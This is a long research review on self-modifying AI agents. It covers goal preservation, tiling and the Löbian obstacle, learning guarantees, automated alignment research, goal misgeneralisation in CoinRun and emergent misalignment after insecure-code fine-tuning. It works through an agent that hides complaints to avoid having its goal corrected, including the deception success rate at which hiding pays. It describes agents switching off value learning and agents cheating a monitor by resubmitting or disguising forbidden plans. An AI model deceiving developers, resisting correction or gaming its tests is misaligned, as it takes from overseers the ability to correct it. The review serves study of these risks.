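| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | Choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100, counted in parcels | 120, counted in rating points | Switches | It adopts an easy goal and then cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | 100 parcels | 100 parcels, because it expects to go on acting as before | Could do either | It damages itself by accident |
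| Realistic | 100 parcels | 70 parcels | Keeps its goal | It resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic case with a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command that makes its utility function give the top score of 1 whatever happens. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, its expected total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10, the highest possible. It no longer has a reason to play well and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back. A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because using it would make its later self win fewer games.

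The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is the best one by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function, in the situations it actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless edits to itself, for example to run faster. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to change their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues point out that his proof showed only that one of the best policies leaves the agent unmodified, while their proof covers all the best policies.

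They concede that it is "nearly tautological" for a realistic agent to do well by its original goal, since that is what it tries to do. By the theorem, its later versions will also do well by that goal. But the theorem applies only to an agent that starts out choosing perfectly and knows exactly what each edit will do to it. A real system with the right way of valuing the future could still lose its goal by misjudging an edit. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports who won, because such tampering leaves the utility function unchanged.

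The email assistant's rule "Treat silence as approval" is close to a hedonistic change. As soon as the assistant adds the rule, its record looks better, because every unanswered message counts as a success. The assistant would adopt the rule if it judged it by the new count, but would see no benefit in it if it used the old one.

### When the goal is wrong

If the developers have chosen the right goal, a realistic agent is easier to predict. It may rewrite its tools, memory and planning, but people still know what it will aim at.

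Suppose that "parcels delivered" turns out to include parcels left in the rain. Complaints pile up, and the developers decide to make the agent value ratings instead. As before, the agent expects to deliver 100 parcels if it keeps its goal and 70 if the goal changes. If it could prevent the change by hiding the complaints, but would deliver 10 fewer parcels as a result, it would expect to deliver 90. The same reasoning as before would then give it a reason to hide the complaints, even though the goal it is protecting is a bad one.

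Everitt and colleagues say that an agent with a wrongly specified goal will resist attempts to change it. Their model doesn't include people who alter the agent from outside, so they are extending their reasoning here, not proving another theorem. Like Soares, Omohundro also expects agents to resist being switched off, even a chess robot.

How hard the agent is to correct depends on how well it can deceive its developers. Suppose they would shut it down permanently if they caught it hiding complaints, leaving it with no parcels. It would gain from hiding them only if it thought its chance of success was above 70/90, or about 78%. A weak agent would accept the correction even though its goal gave it no wish to be corrected. Its good behaviour during early tests would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do once it could deceive people more reliably.

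Developers might try to avoid the problem by building an agent that keeps learning what to value. Everitt and colleagues warn that if this learning works by replacing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to switch it off, since every replacement is a loss by its present goal. The agent could instead have one fixed goal, such as giving customers what they prefer, and treat their feedback as evidence of what that is. It would then have a reason to keep learning, but only while it trusted the feedback.

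A realistic agent may also stop exploring. The delivery agent might sometimes try an unfamiliar road in case it is quicker. If the agent expects to deliver fewer parcels by exploring, it has a reason to remove exploration from its own code, even if its beliefs about the roads are wrong.

### Proof as a condition for change

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they know what an edit will do. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a hypothetical program, the Gödel machine, that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

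The machine works on its ordinary task while another part of it searches for a proof that switching to some new program now would be better than keeping the old code and searching for longer. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and utility function. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program can replace anything, including the proof search.

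Requiring proof appeals to people who want to control the machine because it rules out edits based on guesses. But very few useful facts about the world can be proved. A delivery agent could prove that a new planner finds shorter routes on a map, but not that it will do better in Friday traffic. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine drops the requirement and tests its edits instead.

It is also difficult for an agent to prove that its successors will keep its goals, even in a world simple enough for it to describe completely. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent "tiles" when it builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The original agent needs a reason to trust that all these versions will keep goals like its own. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that a theorem from mathematical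 logic rules out the most obvious kind of trust.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. It states that if such a system can prove "if P is provable in the system, then P is true", it can also prove P. For example, a system that could prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable in the system, then it is true" could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent system therefore can't prove, as a general rule, that everything it proves is true.

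Suppose the delivery agent acts only after proving that an action will lose no parcels. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations that nobody has foreseen. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor acts only when it has proved that the action loses no parcels.
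2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor loses no parcels.

An agent can read its successor's code to establish that the successor will act only when it has proved the action safe. It can't establish that whatever the successor proves is true, because they share a formal system and the agent can't use that system to prove the system itself sound. The successor may be safe, but the agent can't prove it and so can't approve the successor. The agent has the same trouble trusting its own future self, which will also act on proofs the agent hasn't yet seen.

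The agent could prove the second line for a successor with a weaker formal system, but each successor could then approve only one with a still weaker system. If the first agent's system were ten steps above the weakest useful one, the chain would end after ten successors. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and it affects exactly those agents that insist on proof, which are the ones that would most reassure a cautious developer.

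Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle but considered them only a partial answer. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport address that question in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, though he did not show that they would tile. Their paper sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it made its observations.

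An agent that reasons with probabilities can accept a successor it is only fairly sure about. If the delivery agent thinks there is a 95% chance that its successor reasons soundly and delivers 120 parcels, and a 5% chance that it delivers none, it expects 114 deliveries and approves the successor. Developers might find this less acceptable than the agent does, because after 20 successors, each with an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all were sound is about 36%.

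The new results also depend on what the agent knows about its later choices. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of research notes, relaxes the assumption that the agent knows its later version will pick the best action available. The notes show that an error in this knowledge weakens the result by the same amount. If the agent could be wrong by up to 3 parcels, the mathematics rules out only self-modifications that look more than 3 parcels better than leaving itself alone. Ruling out the rest requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every modification it might make.

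Later work has removed the logical barrier for one class of idealised agents but has not given developers a way to certify a real successor. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, proposed the more modest aim of keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed while letting the AI beneath it become very capable. This might make it easier to argue that the AI would end up with the properties developers want. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed outer search is already a simple form of this.

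### Keeping a goal while losing the ability to learn

An agent can keep its goal while its edits to itself damage something else people rely on. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* whether a self-modifying agent can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples.

A learner's capacity is a measure of its flexibility. Suppose the delivery agent predicts that a parcel will be late if it has to travel more than k kilometres, and learns k from past deliveries. This family of rules is rigid, because no value of k fits both a late parcel that went 5 kilometres and a punctual one that went 10. A family of very wavy curves could fit any pattern of late and punctual parcels, even one decided by coin tosses, so a perfect fit would not help the agent predict the next parcel. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of cases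 that a family can fit under every possible labelling. For the rule with k, it is 1.

In standard learning theory, a learner has a guarantee if some number of examples is enough to bring it, with high probability, close to the best rule in its family, whatever process produces the data. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the capacity of everything its edits could lead to is limited. They first applied the limit to each family of rules separately. The 2026 revision of the paper, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, applies it to all the families taken together. Separate limits are not enough because a family with a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move among enough such families can fit anything.

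The paper also shows how an agent could destroy its own guarantee through steps that each look sensible. The agent makes an edit whenever it can prove that the edit will immediately raise its utility. Its utility function rewards a better fit to the data and gives a small bonus for capacity. There is always an edit available that adds capacity without making the fit worse, so the agent keeps accepting such edits and its capacity grows without limit. Without the bonus, an agent with no cap on its capacity can still lose the guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

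Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard with two gates. An edit must keep the agent within a fixed cap on capacity, and it must lower the agent's measured error on reserved examples by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. In the worst case, the true error is 2 points lower than measured before the edit and 2 points higher than measured after it, which still leaves a real improvement of 1 point. An agent that starts with an error of 20% and could at best reach 5% can therefore make at most 15 edits.

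In a numerical experiment on edits to the family of rules, an agent with both gates accepted a few early edits and then stopped, with a lower error on new data. Agents without the gates kept editing, and their error on new data rose as their rules became more complex. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment used an abstract learning problem, not a language model. The paper suggests that a coding agent could go wrong in a similar way. It could keep adding memories, templates and planning steps that each help on a visible set of tests, until it does well on those tests and little else.

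The result applies only if the examples come independently from a process that stays the same, whereas an agent like the email assistant changes its own data. The theory is also worst-case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise far better than such theory suggests. An agent that has lost the guarantee may still learn well, but people can no longer count on that. The safeguard works only if the agent can't weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring every edit to the gates to preserve the cap, but they do not claim to solve the problem completely.

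*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human oversight. It treats human feedback, written principles and runtime safeguards as signals an agent has to learn from. If the agent's edits make it less able to learn, "feedback becomes toothless". On this argument, people could lose the ability to correct an agent that never tried to resist them. That is possible in principle, but the argument extends a worst-case theorem to systems that don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so it needs tests on real agents.

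### Minds that start out untidy

Yudkowsky and Soares expect real AI systems to start with a jumble of preferences, as people do, rather than a single clear goal like the delivery agent's. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask whether a very intelligent AI would notice and repair the flaws in its goals. They think it would fully understand what its developers had wanted. But it would use its current preferences to choose its later ones, so if its current preferences were alien, the later ones would very likely be alien too.

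Proponents of this view, too, draw on human evolution. People who learn that evolution "designed" them to spread their genes don't wish they cared more about doing so. When people try to improve themselves, they use their own sense of what is admirable.

An AI might even remove traits that its developers were glad to see. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of curiosity, which leads a mind to gather information before its use is obvious, and which people value for its own sake. An AI might have the impulse without valuing it, and later replace it with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. They fear that kindness could disappear in a similar way. Small early differences could have large effects, as when a thought someone has at age six shapes the adult they become.

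They expect the AI's main preferences to stop changing eventually. An AI that wants to bake 300-metre cheesecakes would see that wanting them leads to more of them. As in Yudkowsky's earlier argument, it would have a reason to fix false beliefs but not this goal.

This position is more complicated than Omohundro's because goals may change a good deal before they become stable, and it is hard to predict where they will end up. In people, the change doesn't always follow a clear rule. Yudkowsky and Soares mention someone who grows attached to a familiar drive to the shop that began only as a way to get groceries, and people who came to care about the victims of slavery after at first seeing no reason to.

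The people who changed their minds about slavery did so partly because they were already open to arguments and to other people's suffering. An AI that started with a real preference for honesty, or for letting people correct it, could likewise use that preference to choose its later ones. The argument shows that intelligence alone won't repair bad preferences. The conclusion that an AI will end up with alien preferences also assumes that training can't give it good enough ones to begin with.

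### Whether neural networks fit the argument

Today's neural networks don't obviously maximise any utility function. The email assistant's network produces a probability for each action, and it may contain nothing that estimates how good the future would be after an edit. If so, Omohundro's argument would give no reason to expect the assistant to protect its goal or resist correction.

The blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) describes Omohundro's argument as a claim about "AIs of the kind we already have". Omohundro did say that his argument covered all the systems discussed at the conference, but only once they had become powerful enough through learning and self-improvement. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an essay on the goals of advanced AI, is more explicit about which systems it covers. It sets aside the reinforcement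 learning agents of its day and considers future systems with a utility function that scores states of the world.

Omohundro uses the expected utility theorem, a result from economics, to explain why a system without such a function would come to have one. In his example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could go round in circles forever, paying for every leg. An agent avoids all such traps only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Rivals have an incentive to exploit any inconsistency they notice, and he expects a self-improving system to remove even inconsistencies that nobody has exploited yet.

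An agent can act as though it maximises utility without having the kind of goals this argument requires. Everitt and colleagues note that, for an agent that can't modify itself, any policy is the best one by some utility function, namely the function that assigns the highest score to whatever the policy does. In that sense even a thermostat maximises utility. The argument about goals requires an agent that cares about results in the world, such as parcels, and uses that standard to judge its own future versions. Pressure towards consistency might produce such an agent, but the theorem doesn't show how quickly, or whether a system that is useful to people would have to become one.

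In the self-modifying systems built so far, people usually set the standard for keeping an edit. DGM-Hyperagents, for example, keeps edits that score well under a fixed rule, whatever the underlying model may prefer. Qwen3.5 had more control over its own edits. But in that experiment, one edit ruined the smaller model's accuracy on maths problems, so if the model had any goal that depended on solving them, it failed to protect that goal.

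## The view that good training carries over and oversight can continue

If today's networks don't reliably protect any goal, what a self-modifying system does after many updates depends largely on how well its training carries over and on whether people keep correcting it. Some researchers are fairly hopeful about both. They argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities, the reverse of Yudkowsky's claim, and some of them expect AI systems to do much of the checking and repair.

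### Wanting something before knowing how to do it

Byrnes gives a simple version of the argument, although he doubts its conclusion. He does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is already against making one. People can often say whether they would welcome an outcome long before anyone knows how to bring it about. If training can give an AI system such preferences, they can guide it even when it can do things its trainers cannot. When the system is unsure, it can ask a person or act cautiously.

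Byrnes attributes this position to Pope and to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge starts from a conjecture, made in passing in a technical paper about training on human feedback, that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy. Such training often uses these two networks. The reward model learns from people's judgements to score answers, and the policy learns to produce answers that score well.

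Millidge thinks judging is generally easier than acting. One sign of this is that reward models work well even as small additions to a much larger network. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. Young children know what they want years before they are good at getting it, and adults fail more often because they can't reach a good outcome than because they mistake a bad outcome for a good one. Language models also learn about human values with almost no extra effort, since people constantly write about those values.

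He adds that a system judging outcomes can be more cautious than one acting in the world, because it can treat anything uncertain as bad, while the acting system has to explore. Suppose the email assistant scores asking a person at 5, give or take 1, and promising an angry customer a refund at 8, give or take 6. If it uses the low end of each range, it compares 4 with 2 and asks a person. This works only if the range is wide when the score could be far off. An assistant that had learned the wrong goal might score the refund at 8 with almost no uncertainty, and it would then promise the refund even when using the low end.

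The comparison with proofs is also limited, because a proof checker follows exact rules, while judging a business plan means predicting its effects, which can be as hard as writing the plan. Most of Millidge's reasons concern whether a system can tell what people want, whereas Byrnes asks whether it is motivated to act on that knowledge and whether the motivation will last as its options change. Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that learns partly by trial and error. He also warns that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

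OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a direct test whose results count against the view that good training carries over. Researchers trained a model on either aligned or misaligned documents during midtraining, an extra stage between general training and final fine-tuning. The choice of documents affected the model's behaviour in tests that resembled them, but the two versions scored about the same in more realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI calls these early negative results and remains hopeful that other kinds of midtraining will carry over further.

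### Supervising AIs that improve AIs

In 2023 Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler set out a research agenda called *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*. They expected AI systems to shape their own training or that of their successors, and they wanted the process to stay stable over many rounds. They divided improvements into better algorithms and better data. Better algorithms include new network designs, loss functions and ways of adjusting the weights. Data can be improved with more examples, cleaner examples or more useful labels, as when a model rewrites its own training answers to fit a list of principles.

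As in Pope's essay on evolution, they tentatively consider improvement through data the riskier kind, mainly because data shape a model's behaviour more than its design does, and would supervise it first. A different network design might make a model worse at picking up patterns within a conversation, but it would hardly make it more hostile to users. They also think AI is closer to automating the data work, because the language models of 2023 could already do many simple curation tasks about as well as people but were far from doing AI research. They doubt that new algorithms would break existing safety methods. A model with a new type of layer might need a lot of annoying adjustment, but it could probably still learn from human feedback.

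Small faults in training data can grow from one model to the next. The agenda gives the example of a model, slightly biased against one group of people, that removes "factually implausible" texts from the next model's training set. It keeps too many texts hostile to the group and removes too many favourable ones, so the next model is more biased and filters more harshly in turn.

However, people can inspect training data in a meaningful way, which they could not do with Qwen3.5's edit to its own weights. Someone reading the texts the biased model threw out could notice that many praise the same group. Developers can sample and search such data and delete a bad batch before training, though data can also pass on traits that no reader would notice.

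The agenda itself names another limit, semantic drift, in which a model's words stop meaning what they used to. It cites a case in which reinforcement learning on maths problems made a model's final answers more accurate while its written reasoning contained more mistakes. A person checking that reasoning would have got a poor account of how the model reached its answers.

Pope and his co-workers therefore planned to track behaviour as well. Developers commonly test a fine-tuned model with fixed sets of prompts, each designed to reveal a known fault such as toxic language. That can't reveal a change nobody thought to look for. Their alternative has four steps:

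1. Collect many conversations from the model before and after training, and pool them.
2. Have a program group the texts by concept, without telling it what to look for.
3. Have another model give each group a label.
4. Count how many texts in each group came from each version.

If 90% of the texts labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the new version of the model, training may have made it more positive about geese. But if a group of negative statements about geese also comes 90% from the new version, the model just mentions geese more often. The groups can also form around trivial turns of phrase. The researchers hoped that a language model could eventually compare such changes with what the training was supposed to do and point out the surprising ones. They also planned to test whether a model can predict how an event would change its values.

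*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method, a pipeline that proposes differences between two versions of a model and then checks them. One trial involved knowledge editing, which is meant to change only particular facts. On a single collection of prompts, the pipeline confirmed an average of 41 hypotheses about changed behaviour. The edited model produced promotional content and occasional hate speech, and was more likely to treat deception as a means to an end. Tests that looked only at the probabilities of one-word answers mostly missed these changes. The result supports the plan to compare versions, but it also shows that a narrow edit can have wide effects.

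### Claude as an alignment researcher

Once a fault is detected, someone still has to correct it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could do this. They chose ten faults that already had public tests. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

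For each fault, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion weights. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's methods.

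The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9, it has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages across three to five tests, which falls sharply if a method neglects one of them. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% has an ordinary average of about 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

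According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, a tool that stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training against just one test did not generalise, so the variety of tests seems to matter.

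On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. But Anthropic also says that Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, so the top entries were much closer than the averages. Across the study, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents could revise theirs, and their figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore take the comparison to support a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods.

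Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks what people will do once models are smarter than they are. In a further experiment relevant to this question, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples. At a minute each, a person could read them all in 40 hours, but would need 5,000 hours to read the roughly 300,000 pairs of answers used to train Tülu 3, an open model.

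The study also shows that part of Pope's case for putting data first is out of date. AI agents now invent training methods as well as data. When the researchers restricted one run's choice of either training objective or data, the objective mattered more. Pope's agenda counts loss functions as algorithms, so at least some changes to algorithms are far from neutral in their effect on how a model behaves.

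A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and Anthropic says its monitor benefited because they still tended to reveal such plans in their written reasoning.

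A later version of the paper has a more guarded title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The change is fair, because the agents could work on a fault only if people already had a test for it. The researchers didn't check whether the repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would need to in a system that keeps learning. They also worry that harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

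Audits can miss serious faults too. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves questions with no clear test, so AI agents doing this research could produce convincing answers with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe successor, even though no AI had tried to sabotage the work.

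### Byrnes's doubts and the optimists' answers

Byrnes considers three grounds for optimism. One is that people will remain involved at nearly every step of the loop of generation, selection and accumulation, so they can decide whether to use each new option the work opens up. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that the field should aim for this by building AI systems that are good at doing research with people.

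Byrnes likes how people use language models today, but he thinks people remain involved mainly because the models can't run the whole loop alone. He accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers, say, 50% more productive. But plans that assume a tenfold gain, or no human researchers at all, require an AI that can run the loop by itself. He thinks this is the dangerous kind of AI, so plans can't rely on it to make the transition safe. Chen and colleagues' agents found useful repairs largely on their own, which weakens this objection a little, but people had chosen the tests used for selection.

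Cost could also lead companies to stop using human reviewers while they are still needed. One of Chen and colleagues' agents costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers that train the models, while a human researcher costs $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. If a person spent an hour reviewing each of the 150 methods they might produce, the review would cost $22,500. The researchers say the agents produce far too many methods for people to inspect by rerunning them, so they required the short papers and had other copies of Claude check the code. A company in a hurry would have a strong reason to rely on those checks alone.

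One of Byrnes's readers argued that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that keep one model aligned will probably work on the next, and people can fix what they find missing. Byrnes replied that today's models improve because people give them more computing power, more data and better training. That record is weak evidence about a system that improves by learning on its own. He grants that the problem he raises would disappear if AI systems always shared their supervisors' concepts and powers and people corrected them continuously, but he calls that assumption dubious.

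Another hope is that an AI can safely run the loop alone because its good motivation will last. An AI asked to design a protein would, on this view, be inventive about the protein and leave everything else as it was. Byrnes wonders what would stop it from also being inventive about its own drives, as people were when they turned a liking for exploration into video games. Soares has argued that the thinking needed for hard problems leads a system to reflect on itself and then to reinterpret what it wants. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees, and he considers the approach neither safe by default nor doomed.

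Byrnes also doubts that a helpful AI would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, though he thinks its risks far outweigh its benefits. An AI that solved the technical problems they gave it wouldn't help, because a lack of technical skill isn't why they fund the research. An AI that tried to talk them out of it would need better judgement than the people whose preferences it had learned. A reader suggested that the AI could describe the results of each plan and let people decide. Byrnes answered that it would still have to choose what to mention and which comparisons to draw, so its judgement would shape the decision.

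The remaining argument is that developers can do better than Ev. They can look inside a network and supervise it after training. They might also build its goal from a concept it has already learned, such as human flourishing. Another reader argued that such a goal should carry over well because a concept, unlike a taste for sugar, still applies in new situations. Byrnes says only that these plans are not completely certain to cause human extinction. The goal would have to survive any number of rounds without correction, and there is no historical case to learn from.

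Byrnes mentions another option, which he calls a cop-out. Developers could choose social and moral drives they are happy with, give them to AI systems, and accept whatever the systems come to want, much as people entrust the future to the next generation. That might turn out well, but the developers would be giving up on predicting the outcome.

In *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, Millidge also argues that systems which keep learning require feedback control, not just one good round of training. A thermostat uses feedback control when it repeatedly measures and corrects the temperature. Suppose each round of self-modification adds one unit of drift, and people then remove a quarter of the accumulated total. The drift levels off at three units, whereas without correction it would reach 100 after 100 rounds.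 But if tests miss a tenth of the new drift each round, the undetected part still builds up to 10 units over those 100 rounds.

### What this view predicts

If Millidge and Pope are right, a system that gains new skills through its own learning should still treat people well when it uses those skills, including on tasks its trainers could not have shown it. Changes for the worse should usually be gradual enough for people to notice by comparing one version with the next. Repairs that work on one model should also tend to work on its successors. The view from open-ended learning predicts that the skills will carry over without the good behaviour, though nothing may seem wrong for a long time.

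In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal suggest instead that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even without a sudden turn. They expect this even if people use fixed but unreliable tests to pick the modifications that look best. To check, developers could let a system modify itself for many rounds and keep some tests out of the selection. Results on the reserved tests should stay close to results on the others if good training carries over, and diverge if Clymer and colleagues are right.

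Chen and colleagues found that Petri results improved as scores on the agents' target tests rose, which fits the hopeful prediction. But each method started training from the original small model, so no model went through repeated rounds of changes.

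## The view that chosen scenarios already give less control than they seem to

Clymer and colleagues ask what many rounds of change do to a system that starts out aligned. Other researchers doubt that even training on chosen scenarios reliably produces the behaviour people want in the first place. If they are right, such training is a weaker standard of comparison than it looks, and a developer who lets a system modify itself gives up less control than it seems.

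### Many rules fit the same examples

The email assistant's developers marked 1,000 messages. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe each message, such as whether the sender is a known supplier, and the assistant only has to decide whether to ask a person. That allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible messages. If the marked messages all differ, 1,047,576 remain, and for each of those a rule could either ask a person or not. So 2 to the power of 1,047,576 rules get every training example right, but only one of them agrees with the developers about every possible message.

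Gradient descent doesn't pick among these rules at random. Neural networks favour simple patterns, which usually helps them with new cases, but a simple pattern can also be the wrong one. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the example of a network that learns to associate insects with the leaves behind them and then fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. They write a trained model's shortfall as a sum of errors:

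L(f) − L(f*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

L is the loss over all the situations the model will encounter after release, f is the trained model, and f* is the best model possible. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best weights, and approximation error arises because any real network is limited in what it can represent. Estimation error arises because the model learns from a finite sample, and it is the error that can leave the model with a wrong goal.

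Maier and colleagues conclude that training almost never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. That is true but weak, since one misread message would prove it. They also argue that strong optimisation is liable to turn such gaps into loss of control, but this argument requires further assumptions about how capable systems behave. The point about samples holds without them. Testing the assistant on 200 held-back messages doesn't remove the problem, because those messages come from the same mailbox and contain the same coincidences.

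### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment showed how such a coincidence can mislead an agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

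For the test, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it pursues something other than the intended goal. The scoring rewarded only the coin, so it wasn't at fault. But in training, going right led to the same score as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

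The agent's test score can hide this. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably accidents. The standard agent also ran straight past coins.

Looking inside the agent would not have settled what goal it was pursuing. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. A developer who had read the critic's estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

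Sometimes the training examples don't even imply a right answer. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, but nothing in the training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the original result, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. Chosen examples can therefore teach the right goal if people notice which two things always occur together and separate them. This is easy with a coin and a wall but much harder with a thousand emails, in which every angry customer might also happen to have written a long message.

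### Bad code and bad behaviour elsewhere

A small game agent shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it happens in language models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a more surprising failure in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader and worse behaviour.

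The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the often-quoted figure of about 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the fairer estimate. Among open models, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which gave misaligned answers 6% of the time but incoherent ones 33%.

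*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in controls run by Betley's group, the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore seemed to depend on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who trusted it, and not on the flaws alone.

People had chosen this data set and could read all of it, yet the result was very hard to foresee. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) mentions a survey of experts, taken before the result was published, which showed that it was highly unexpected.

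Later experiments have made prediction only a little easier. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and compared the results. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in one run but not in the other, so repeating the same training didn't always give the same result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four large models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

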